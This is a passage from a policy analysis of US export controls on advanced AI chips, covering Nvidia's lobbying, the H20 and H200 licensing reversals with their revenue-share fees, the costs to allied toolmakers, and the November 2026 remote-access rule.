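Olson's theory doesn't easily explain why anyone would organise for a diffuse benefit such as national security. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that a policy with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits can pass if a political entrepreneur takes up the cause, often with the help of a scandal. Banks and Warren fit this description. A senator who leads on China gains attention and a reputation, which are private rewards for providing a public benefit.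 But Nvidia will still want to sell chips after a scandal has faded. If the Blackwell ban becomes law in December 2026 and lasts only the minimum 18 months, it will expire in mid-2028, and its supporters will have to win again to restore it.

### How computer limits loosened in the 1990s

In the 1990s, American computer makers repeatedly won increases in the speed of the machines they could export without a licence. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Early in 1994 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. In October 1995 it announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers. The third, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, had separate thresholds for civilian and military buyers.

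The table gives the thresholds above which an exporter needed a licence for a third-tier country.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Some of this loosening only kept up with technology. A fixed threshold would have become stricter every year as it covered more ordinary machines. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they became about 18 times faster between the first and last dates. But the civilian threshold rose 27-fold and the military one 95-fold, so some of the loosening went beyond technological progress, most clearly for military buyers.

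The industry's main arguments were that ordinary business servers would soon exceed the limits, that foreign manufacturers would take any sales Americans lost, that buyers could link several small computers to match a large one, and that export revenue paid for the research that kept American companies ahead. Apple used the rules in a 1999 advertisement, which boasted that its Power Mac G4 was the first personal computer the US government had classified as a weapon.

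In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the administration had relied heavily on a Stanford study to justify its new thresholds. The study had little evidence for its claim that nobody could control computers of that speed, and it had not examined what countries of concern might do with them. Two years later, the same office concluded that the controls were ineffective, partly because buyers could link weaker computers together. The industry was right that the controls were ineffective, even though it stood to profit from that conclusion.

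In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded to the scandal in 1997 by requiring companies to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries, and by imposing a 180-day wait before the president could raise that level. These restrictions began to loosen within about three years. By early 2000 the notification level had risen to 6,500 MTOPS, and later that year Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days.

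The computer industry's precedent suggests that an industry can keep winning exceptions without one dominant company. IBM, Sun, Compaq, Dell and others shared the gains, and they were few enough to campaign together. The precedent is a weaker guide to how long today's controls can last, because by 2000 shops and offices worldwide were buying fast computers, whereas the newest AI chips go mostly to a limited number of large data centres. Officials can therefore still argue that it is possible to control them.

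Oil companies and exporters ran a wider campaign against American sanctions in the same decade, with mixed results. In 1995 President Clinton stopped the oil company Conoco from developing an Iranian offshore field, a deal worth about $1 billion, and the French company Total took the contract. Two years later exporters launched USA Engage, a coalition of more than 600 companies and trade groups, which argued that sanctions imposed by one country rarely worked and gave business to foreign competitors. In 2000 Congress largely exempted food and medicine from such sanctions, a change farm groups also wanted. But a broader bill to reform sanctions failed, and in 2001 the House voted 409 to 6 to renew penalties on foreign investors in Iranian and Libyan oil. The oil companies had billions at stake in that law, but they faced small, determined groups, including pro-Israel organisations and the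 families of people killed in the Lockerbie bombing.

### Did lobbying change the outcome?

The defence bills of 2025 and 2026 are unusually comparable because Nvidia faced the same president and many of the same senators both times, and asked the White House for the same kind of help. Nvidia got what it wanted in 2025, but chip restrictions reached the final text of the 2026 bill. Lobbying and access were therefore not enough by themselves to keep them out.

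The defeat of the GAIN AI Act in 2025 does not show that lobbying was necessary. The White House already disliked the bill, the House had never adopted it, and critics had reasonable objections to its design. Negotiators might have dropped it even if Nvidia had spent nothing. Isolating the effect of lobbying would require knowing what the White House and the negotiators would have done without it, and no filing records that.

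The scandal aside, Nvidia had less to lose in China in 2026. It no longer expected any revenue from data centre chips there, and Bernstein, an investment research firm, projected that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from roughly 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026. That gave the company less reason to fight, although it was still pressing the White House in September. The bills had also been in preparation for months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes their final push to bipartisan criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with export law, so the scandal probably sped up bills that already had support.

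The industry is also divided. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic now has a larger lobbying budget than Nvidia, but it does not directly offset Nvidia's, because in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement.

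This division helps a denial coalition, because American developers and cloud companies benefit when their Chinese competitors have fewer chips. A restraint agreement would limit the same American companies, so they would have much less commercial reason to want it enforced, and many could side with Nvidia. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $66.6 million on lobbying in 2025, nearly 14 times as much as Nvidia. Some AI companies favour more regulation, however, and might support an agreement that bound their rivals too.

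## The US reversal on Nvidia sales to China, 2025 to 2026

The American government has itself made the largest exceptions so far to its chip controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it also allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The coalition's leading enforcer was the first member to loosen the controls on a large scale, and it asked for a share of the proceeds in return.

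### The H20 decisions

In April the US government began requiring a licence for every H20 chip going to China, which led Nvidia to write down $5.5 billion. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. President Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent.

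The arrangement surprised many people in Washington. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips" (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

Nvidia then shipped very few H20s to China. Fortune (2025) reported that in late August Nvidia estimated it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of them that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. A 15 percent share would have brought the US government $300 million to $750 million. But Chinese officials were discouraging purchases, and by November Nvidia's sales of data centre chips to China were close to zero, according to Fortune.

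### The H200 decision and its licences

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25 percent. He said he had told President Xi Jinping, who had responded positively. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

This was a bigger step than the July decision, which had only restored a trade that was legal until April. The H200 has more than six times the H20's peak processing performance and more than three times the threshold for the American licence requirement. China had been unable to buy chips of this class legally since the first controls.

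In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny licences for the H200 and began to review each application separately. Sellers had to meet several conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States.

Nvidia helped write the detailed terms. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had asked him to take part. AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026) reports that Teter sent draft terms to Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, asked whether they could comply, and passed their edits to American officials. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, since a condition that no buyer can meet amounts to a ban. It is less usual for the seller to run the consultation, and for a rival country's companies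 to edit the terms on which they receive a controlled technology.

BIS approved licences to sell more than 879,000 AI chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

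EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, label the entries "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in October assumed no revenue from data centre computing chips in China, but the company then sold $2.4 billion of them.

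### The halt of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, while Nvidia's board was looking into the spying allegations. Unnamed American officials made the allegations, which Beijing denies. On 16 November, BIS announced its new rule on remote access to AI chips.

The next day Nvidia's board created a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance, and the company's trade compliance team now reports to the committee, according to *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026). The company told investors the same day that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

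Huang was away for 11 days. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after hearing from senior American officials, but kept the committee and began looking for a chief compliance officer. NVIDIA did not mention shipments to China when it announced his return.

Testimony published in December suggests Nvidia's compliance system needed attention. Teter said no single executive had overall responsibility for export controls, although Huang had told the same committees that Teter was mainly in charge. Teter also knew of no checks inside China to confirm that authorised customers were using the H200s. Nvidia was introducing software to track its chips, but he said it did not suit the older Hopper generation. In October 2025, Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after failing to carry out a satisfactory inspection of one of Megaspeed's Malaysian sites, but it did not tell the US government.

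Nvidia has not explained the halt, and nothing made public suggests that the government ordered it. The new committee may have wanted to review the trade first. The company may also have decided that the sales were not worth the trouble while Congress was preparing new restrictions and China was limiting imports. Either way, the company chose not to use its licences, and the government's exception for the H200 was still in place.

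### Whether the government collected its share

Nvidia shipped a small number of H20s but never paid the government its 15 percent of the sales. Teter testified that the company had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" (quoted in Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). His legal reasons were that the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the controls, forbids the government to charge a fee for considering an export licence, and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

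For the H200 the administration found another method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after Teter's interview that officials had devised a 25 percent tariff to replace a direct payment, according to The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*. A tariff is a tax on imports, so it may seem an odd way to charge for an export. It works because of the route that the chips take:

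1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.
2. The chips enter the United States for the independent testing that the licensing rule requires.
3. On entry they incur a 25 percent tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation in January 2026. Chips for American data centres are exempt.
4. The tested chips leave for China.

A lawyer could argue that this is in effect an export tax. Nvidia is the company best placed to bring that case, but it has little reason to sue the government that grants its licences.

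At 25 percent, the government was due an estimated $600 million on the $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October, but it is not confirmed that the Treasury received that sum. The actual amount could be lower if the chips were declared at customs for less than Chinese customers paid, or if some of them entered the United States in another quarter.

### How a share of the revenue changes enforcement

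An enforcer normally bears the costs of enforcing a ban and earns nothing from the prohibited trade. Under a revenue share, it earns money only from the exceptions it grants, and it earns from every one.

Suppose a government approves a sale if

b + f > h

where h is the security harm it expects per dollar of sales, f is its share of the revenue and b is any other benefit, such as jobs or a concession from the buyer's government. Take a sale with 20 cents of expected harm and 5 cents of other benefits per dollar. Without a fee, the government refuses. With a fee of 25 cents, it approves, even though the chip is exactly as dangerous as before.

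The chip fee seems to have come from haggling. Huang testified that Trump opened at 50 percent, that Huang suggested 15, and that Huang accepted 25 when Trump settled on it. Teter remembered Trump asking what would happen at 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent, and Huang warning that 25 would make the sales unviable. A fee can be sensible if it reflects the harm. Governments tax pollution on this principle, so that a factory keeps polluting only if its output is worth more than the damage. Neither Huang nor Teter described an estimate of the damage the chips might do, and the money does not go towards repairing it.

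The next table applies these rates to the $2.4 billion quarter. It assumes that Nvidia earned its company-wide gross margin of 74.8 percent and paid the whole fee without raising its prices.

| Government's share | Government receives | Nvidia's gross profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.80 billion |
| 15% | $360 million | $1.44 billion |
| 25% | $600 million | $1.20 billion |
| 50% | $1.20 billion | $0.60 billion |

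On these assumptions, Nvidia would have made a gross profit even with a 50 percent fee, which casts doubt on Huang's warning about a 25 percent fee. He may have assumed a lower margin on these chips, or feared that Chinese customers would refuse to pay more. The 25 percent fee takes a third of Nvidia's gross profit, which gives the company somewhat less reason to campaign for exceptions but gives the government more reason to grant them.

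The government's financial gain was small. At $600 million a quarter, it would collect $2.4 billion a year, compared with total federal revenue of more than $5 trillion. No government would relax a serious security rule for that amount alone. Huang, who has an interest in a high figure, told the committees that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. Even 25 percent of that would be $25 billion, or about half of one percent of federal revenue. The payment's political value may have mattered more, because it let the president present an exception as a good deal for taxpayers. The licensing officers at BIS gain nothing from the payment, so any temptation to relax the rules is likely to come from above them.

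Revenue sharing also makes exceptions for newer chips look more attractive, because those chips cost more and a percentage fee on them yields more. These are the products that the controls are meant to withhold. Huang said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 percent on Blackwell sales. Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about the government taking an equity stake in Nvidia. With a stake, the government would benefit from all of the company's sales, including those to foreign cloud providers that serve Chinese customers, so a stricter rule on remote access would reduce the value of its shares.

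A fee on legal sales would, however, support enforcement against smugglers. The government collects nothing on smuggled chips, so it has a financial reason to stop them, much as it pursues untaxed cigarettes. The fee does nothing to limit how many chips China receives legally.

### Pressure from Nvidia

Some evidence supports each of three explanations for the reversal: company pressure, bargaining with Beijing, and a sincere belief that the chips posed little risk. All three could be true, and different officials may have had different motives.

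The sworn testimony is strong evidence that company pressure helped cause the H200 decision. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Teter said Huang drove the push to sell the chip in China. Huang negotiated the fee with the president in person, and Reuters describes months of lobbying before the licensing change. Nvidia then helped draft the licence terms.

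Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that someone from the White House asked Nvidia in October 2025 for $25 million towards Trump's new ballroom. Nvidia paid and asked not to be named. The H200 announcement came about two months later. The donation was five times Nvidia's lobbying budget for the year, but only about 2 percent of its estimated gross profit, after the fee, on one quarter of licensed sales. The timing suggests a connection but cannot establish that the donation secured the decision. Since the White House made the request, it may have been pressuring Nvidia as much as Nvidia was pressuring it.

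Nvidia's pressure was fairly constant, so something else must help to explain why it succeeded when it did. The company had opposed the controls for years while two administrations tightened them, and its objections did not prevent the H20 restriction in April 2025. It also did not get everything it wanted. Huang told the committees that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), but the ban on those sales survived.

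### Bargaining over rare earths

The timing of the H20 decision fits the trade dispute with China well. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the powerful magnets in cars, missiles and many electronic devices. In April 2025, as the two countries raised tariffs on each other, Beijing began to require export licences for several rare earths, and some carmakers soon ran short of magnets. The two governments agreed in London in June to ease restrictions on both sides, and the H20 decision followed in July.

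Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the administration had included the H20 in the deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the chip restriction a negotiating chip that Washington had used in its talks with Beijing. These statements are unusually direct evidence that the chip and magnet decisions were linked, although officials defending an unpopular decision might exaggerate what they got for it.

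The same sequence happened again in the autumn. China announced much broader controls on rare earths in October 2025, then suspended them for a year when Trump met Xi at the end of the month. The H200 announcement followed less than six weeks later. Reuters describes the arrangement as a special licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated. When the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry complained that it had departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). The complaint does not prove that the consensus covered chips, since Beijing has reason to interpret the consensus broadly.

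China did not act as though it had won a concession, which weakens this explanation. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 and later limited imports of the H200. Beijing may have valued the right to buy the chips more than the chips themselves, because it could then admit as many as its own chip industry could tolerate. It might also have valued an American retreat as a precedent. Still, if Washington gave up the H200 control in return for rare earths, it offered something Beijing only partly wanted. The 25 percent fee is also hard to explain as part of a concession, because it made the chips more expensive to sell to China.

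### A belief that the chips posed little risk

Some officials defended the sales on the merits. Lutnick argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product and that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology if they could buy it. David Sacks had similar ambitions for American chips. On this view, the controls should block sales of the newest chips to China but allow older ones, which is roughly what the administration did.

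But the same administration had restricted the H20 on security grounds in April 2025 and released it three months later. The chip had not changed, so any new judgement must have concerned its effects on China, and officials published no assessment supporting such a judgement. The argument that the H20 was too weak to matter also cannot justify selling the H200, which has more than six times its performance. On the day of the H200 announcement, the Justice Department made public a case against a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors described the chips as a serious matter of national security.

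The licensing process also shows little sign of careful risk assessment. Huang told Congress he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Yet the government had asked Nvidia for help with the security conditions, and Nvidia knew of no checks on the chips after they arrived. Officials would have had little reason to set conditions unless they saw some danger in the H200, and in that case they would have wanted someone to verify that buyers complied.

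Bargaining best explains the July decision, because the timing fits and the ministers responsible said so. Company pressure probably mattered more in December. The October truce gave Trump a reason to offer Beijing something, but Huang's campaign explains why the offer was a chip and why it came with a price. The belief that older chips were fairly safe helps explain why Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales, but it explains much less about the timing of his decisions.

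### Why the leader loosened first

In the Iraq case, by contrast, the leading enforcer, the United States, defended the embargo from 1990 until it invaded in 2003, while Russia, France and China pressed for repeal. In 2002 the United States supported a simpler system for civilian imports, but not an end to the embargo.

The United States led the controls on chips and relaxed them early. It decided to allow H20 sales two years and nine months after the first controls of October 2022. That interval slightly overstates the speed of the reversal, because the decision only undid a restriction imposed that spring. The first large exception to the original controls, for the H200, came after three years and two months. The Netherlands and Japan, meanwhile, kept their licence requirements for chipmaking machines.

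The distribution of the gains explains much of the difference. Baghdad was steering its business away from American companies, so the United States had little to gain commercially by leaving. Washington also saw Saddam Hussein as a serious threat. In the earlier inequality, the United States therefore had a low G and a high L. With chips, an American company benefits most from an exception, and the revenue share lets the American government benefit too.

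The inequality might still imply that a leader should be the last to leave. The chance p that a member's defection would bring down the coalition may be slight for a small member, but it should be close to 1 for the country that makes the rules and designs the chips. The H200 decision shows how a leader can lower that chance by leaving in stages. An exception for one older chip leaves the ban on newer ones in place, so each step carries only a small risk of collapse. If p is 5 percent, even a modest gain could justify a step, although a series of such steps could eventually remove most of the control.

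The chip controls are also legally easier to relax than the Iraq embargo was. The United States or Britain could keep the embargo in place with a veto, so it lasted as long as either wanted. An American president can relax the chip controls without the consent of Congress or any ally.

This is partly reassuring for an AI treaty, because its designers could require a collective decision before anyone granted an exception. But a veto over repeal would not have stopped a leading state from tolerating evasion, as the United States did with its waivers for Turkey and Jordan. The chip case is also only one reversal under one president. Another administration with the same commercial incentives might have kept the restrictions, as the previous one did.

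### Fatigue or a change of policy

Whether the reversal counts as enforcement fatigue depends on which explanation is right.

If the rare earths dispute drove the July decision, it was close to fatigue, because China had made the wider trade conflict more damaging and the United States gave up part of a security measure to limit the damage. If Nvidia's lost sales drove the December decision, that was fatigue too, since the burden was the opportunity cost of restraint. But if officials sincerely concluded that selling older chips would serve American security better than withholding them, that was a change of policy rather than fatigue. The fee raises another possibility, that the government keeps the controls partly because it can charge for exceptions. Such a government would not want to abolish the controls altogether, because it would lose the fees.

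The administration tightened the rule on the H20 and abandoned the change within about three months. Governments do not usually tire of a measure that fast, so slowly declining will is a poor explanation for the reversal. China's restrictions on rare earths suddenly made the rule more damaging for the US to keep, which is a more plausible explanation.

In November 2026 the US government added a demanding new rule in a week when Trump was due to visit China, which suggests that it was again willing to annoy Beijing. This complicates both readings. If the government had simply grown tired, it should have kept loosening controls. However, fatigue can be reversed, and this recovery followed a scandal that made leniency towards Nvidia politically risky. It is also too early to tell whether the new willingness will last.

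The November rule could be part of a consistent policy of selling China older chips under licence while blocking indirect access to newer ones. The government left the H200 exception in place, which supports this reading. But such a policy would have required the rule from the start, and Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips abroad throughout the period when Washington was approving H200 sales.

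A simpler explanation is that the government never had one settled policy. The administration was divided over how to regulate foreign sales of advanced chips when it issued the November rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Cabinet members had earlier objected when Trump considered selling China a reduced Blackwell chip. Officials who favoured sales prevailed in 2025, and those who favoured controls gained influence once the scandal broke. The changes in policy may therefore reflect shifts in influence between two groups rather than one government losing and regaining its resolve. Either way, an ally deciding whether to keep its own controls has to plan for another reversal.

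## What chip controls cost allies and countries that host data centres

The United States wrote the chip controls and can charge for exceptions to them, while its allies give up sales and collect no such fee. Countries such as Malaysia, which host data centres full of American chips, never joined the coalition but have to follow its rules. Growth in AI's value affects allies and hosts differently, because the United States needs technology that allied suppliers own and controls the technology that hosts depend on.

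### Allies that make chips and chipmaking machines

The Dutch company ASML's sales to China grew after the controls began. China provided about 14 percent of ASML's revenue in 2022 and 36 percent in 2024, partly because Chinese factories rushed to buy the older machines that remained legal. China still accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, and the company expected that share to fall to roughly a fifth in 2026.

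The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In September 2023 it began to require licences for the more advanced models of the previous generation, deep ultraviolet machines. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models that the United States had been restricting on its own. But it resisted American requests to stop ASML from maintaining machines already in China. These machines need spare parts and regular visits from engineers, so a ban on maintenance would gradually shut down production that the Netherlands had allowed.

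Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, without naming China as the target. Its largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, made a little over 40 percent of its sales in China in the year to March 2025. Japan too was reluctant to restrict maintenance. Chinese officials reportedly warned in 2024 that they would retaliate against further limits, and Toyota feared losing minerals it needed for its cars. An ally's losses can therefore extend to industries other than chipmaking.

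South Korea did not join the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023. About a third of its chip exports went to mainland China in 2024. When the controls began, its two big memory makers also manufactured there, with Samsung making roughly 40 percent of its flash memory in Xi'an and SK Hynix a similar share of its working memory in Wuxi. Seoul focused on getting American permission to keep those factories supplied. Washington gave the companies open-ended permission in October 2023, then withdrew it in 2025 and replaced it with annual approvals, which let it ask for something in return each year.

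So far the controls have cost these suppliers less than their exposure to China suggests. ASML could sell its most advanced machines to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and Chinese buyers offset much of the remaining loss by stockpiling older models. Both sources of relief are temporary. If Chinese orders keep falling and the AI boom slows, the Dutch and Japanese governments will face more pressure from their toolmakers than when they agreed to the restrictions in 2023.

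### Renting chips that China cannot buy

A Chinese company that may not buy an advanced chip can rent one abroad through remote access:

1. A data centre operator in, say, the Malaysian state of Johor buys servers and installs them there.
2. The Chinese customer sends its data and code over a network and trains a model on the servers.
3. The customer downloads the finished model, which is a set of files.

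When a data centre abroad runs chips for a Chinese company, no chip enters China, so customs officers have nothing to seize. The operator earns rent and the host country gets the investment. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

Companies generally treated such rentals as lawful before November 2026. American rules required a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, but a Malaysian or Singaporean operator could buy the chips itself and sell computing time. Officials have since taken a stricter view of some past deals, a view the law firm Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

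### What the hosts gain

South-east Asia offered American and Chinese technology companies land, electricity and governments eager to do business with both. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes this professed neutrality as part of the region's appeal.

Malaysia's gains from hosting data centres are the most visible. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, it approved data centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). That was 35.2 percent of all investment Malaysia approved in the period and roughly 6 percent of a year's GDP.

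Those approvals overstate the country's gain, because much of the money pays for imported chips and the profits go largely to foreign owners. If only a fifth of it stayed in Malaysia, as wages, construction contracts and taxes, and half of that depended on Chinese customers, Malaysia would have about 0.6 percent of GDP at stake. Both fractions are guesses, but that is more than six times the share of GDP that India gained from buying discounted Russian oil in late November 2026. The gain also comes from only 86 projects, so the people who would lose it are easy to organise.

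Singapore gains more from trade, finance and company headquarters than from the data centres themselves. Many of the region's cloud companies are headquartered there, including Megaspeed, which American and Singaporean authorities are investigating.

The Gulf states have cheap energy and large investment funds, and they have already accepted American conditions in return for chips. The Emirati company G42 valued access to American chips more than its Chinese partnerships, and it removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the Trump administration agreed on a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and that November Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to each of G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

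### The AI Diffusion Rule

With the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went in almost the whole world. Most countries outside the 18 exempt partners would each have had a default allocation equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Companies could have exceeded it by qualifying for a special status that required security measures and reports. The rule aimed to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest allies.

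The exempt group left out several friendly countries, including Poland, a NATO member, and Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. A government that had done nothing to help China would have had to accept a limit on an industry it hoped to build, because chips might leak from other countries.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster describes protests at the time from industry and American partners and allies. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

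A broad coalition closes more of the routes by which chips reach China, but each added country has to bear some of the burden, and most have less reason than the United States to fear Chinese AI. The Diffusion Rule gave them little in return beyond permission to buy a limited number of chips. The rule's withdrawal is weak evidence that a worldwide scheme would have collapsed from fatigue, because nobody ever had to comply with it. Foreign objections may have mattered less than either the change of president or Nvidia's lobbying.

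### The rule of November 2026

Eighteen months later, Washington adopted a narrower replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to export advanced chips to five countries where officials see a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The Gulf states are not on the list, but exports to most of them already needed a licence.

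Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips.

The restriction on remote access applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The unit combines speed and precision:

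total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take roughly two years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4.

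The limit is tiny by commercial standards. With cooling, 760 H100s need about one megawatt of electricity. Malaysia's 117 data centre projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, or an average of about 200 megawatts each. An operator that rents even one percent of an average site to Chinese AI developers could exceed the limit.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres networked to work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 500 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It would find it very difficult to train one large model that way, but it could use the chips to serve finished models to users or run many small experiments.

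Operators can also apply for a licence to exceed the limit, which officials will consider case by case. Those already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The restriction exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products to show online shoppers or which videos to show social media users. The exemption lets hosts keep some of their Chinese business, though inspectors may struggle to tell whether a chip is being used to recommend videos or to train a language model.

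The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments directly. Countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. The bureau could also blacklist companies involved in evasion or temporarily cut off their supplies. It is treating a host's inaction as defection, even if the host never agreed to enforce anything.

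The rule covers "Super Intelligence". According to a footnote, an executive order has replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with this term, so the rule is not limited to AI far more capable than people.

### How the five governments responded

Two days after officials announced the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply. He also said he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports from Malaysian data centres and that "we cannot simply accuse." On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia told operators not to host or serve any of them.

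Malaysia was more assertive a week later, when Johari complained in parliament that Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing who was importing the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He wanted Washington to provide the importers' names. The request may be sincere or an excuse, and it should soon become clear which. Licence applications and the reports on exempt sales will give American officials much of that information for new shipments. If they share it and Malaysia still does little, a lack of information will no longer explain why.

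Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese companies from investing or making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying that, under one condition, American companies' chips made in Malaysia could go only to the United States. The November rule mainly covers chips going into the five countries, so he may have been describing a separate part of the trade talks.

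Singapore said it was studying the measure and discussing "trusted access" for its companies with American officials. Its ministries added that they did not condone using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They promised to act against companies that break Singapore's own laws, which is a narrower commitment than enforcing American laws.

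Thailand's Board of Investment expected US chip export controls to have no effect on the country because its main digital investors are American, as bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports. The central bank forecast a limited impact, subject to conditions, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). Thai operators have more reason to worry because the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over them, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026).

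Indonesia began a review, and CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) describes analysts' warnings about lost investment. By 27 November its digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, had prepared three measures to address US chip export controls (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). A few days later the United States said it was ready to cooperate on secure AI exports (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026).

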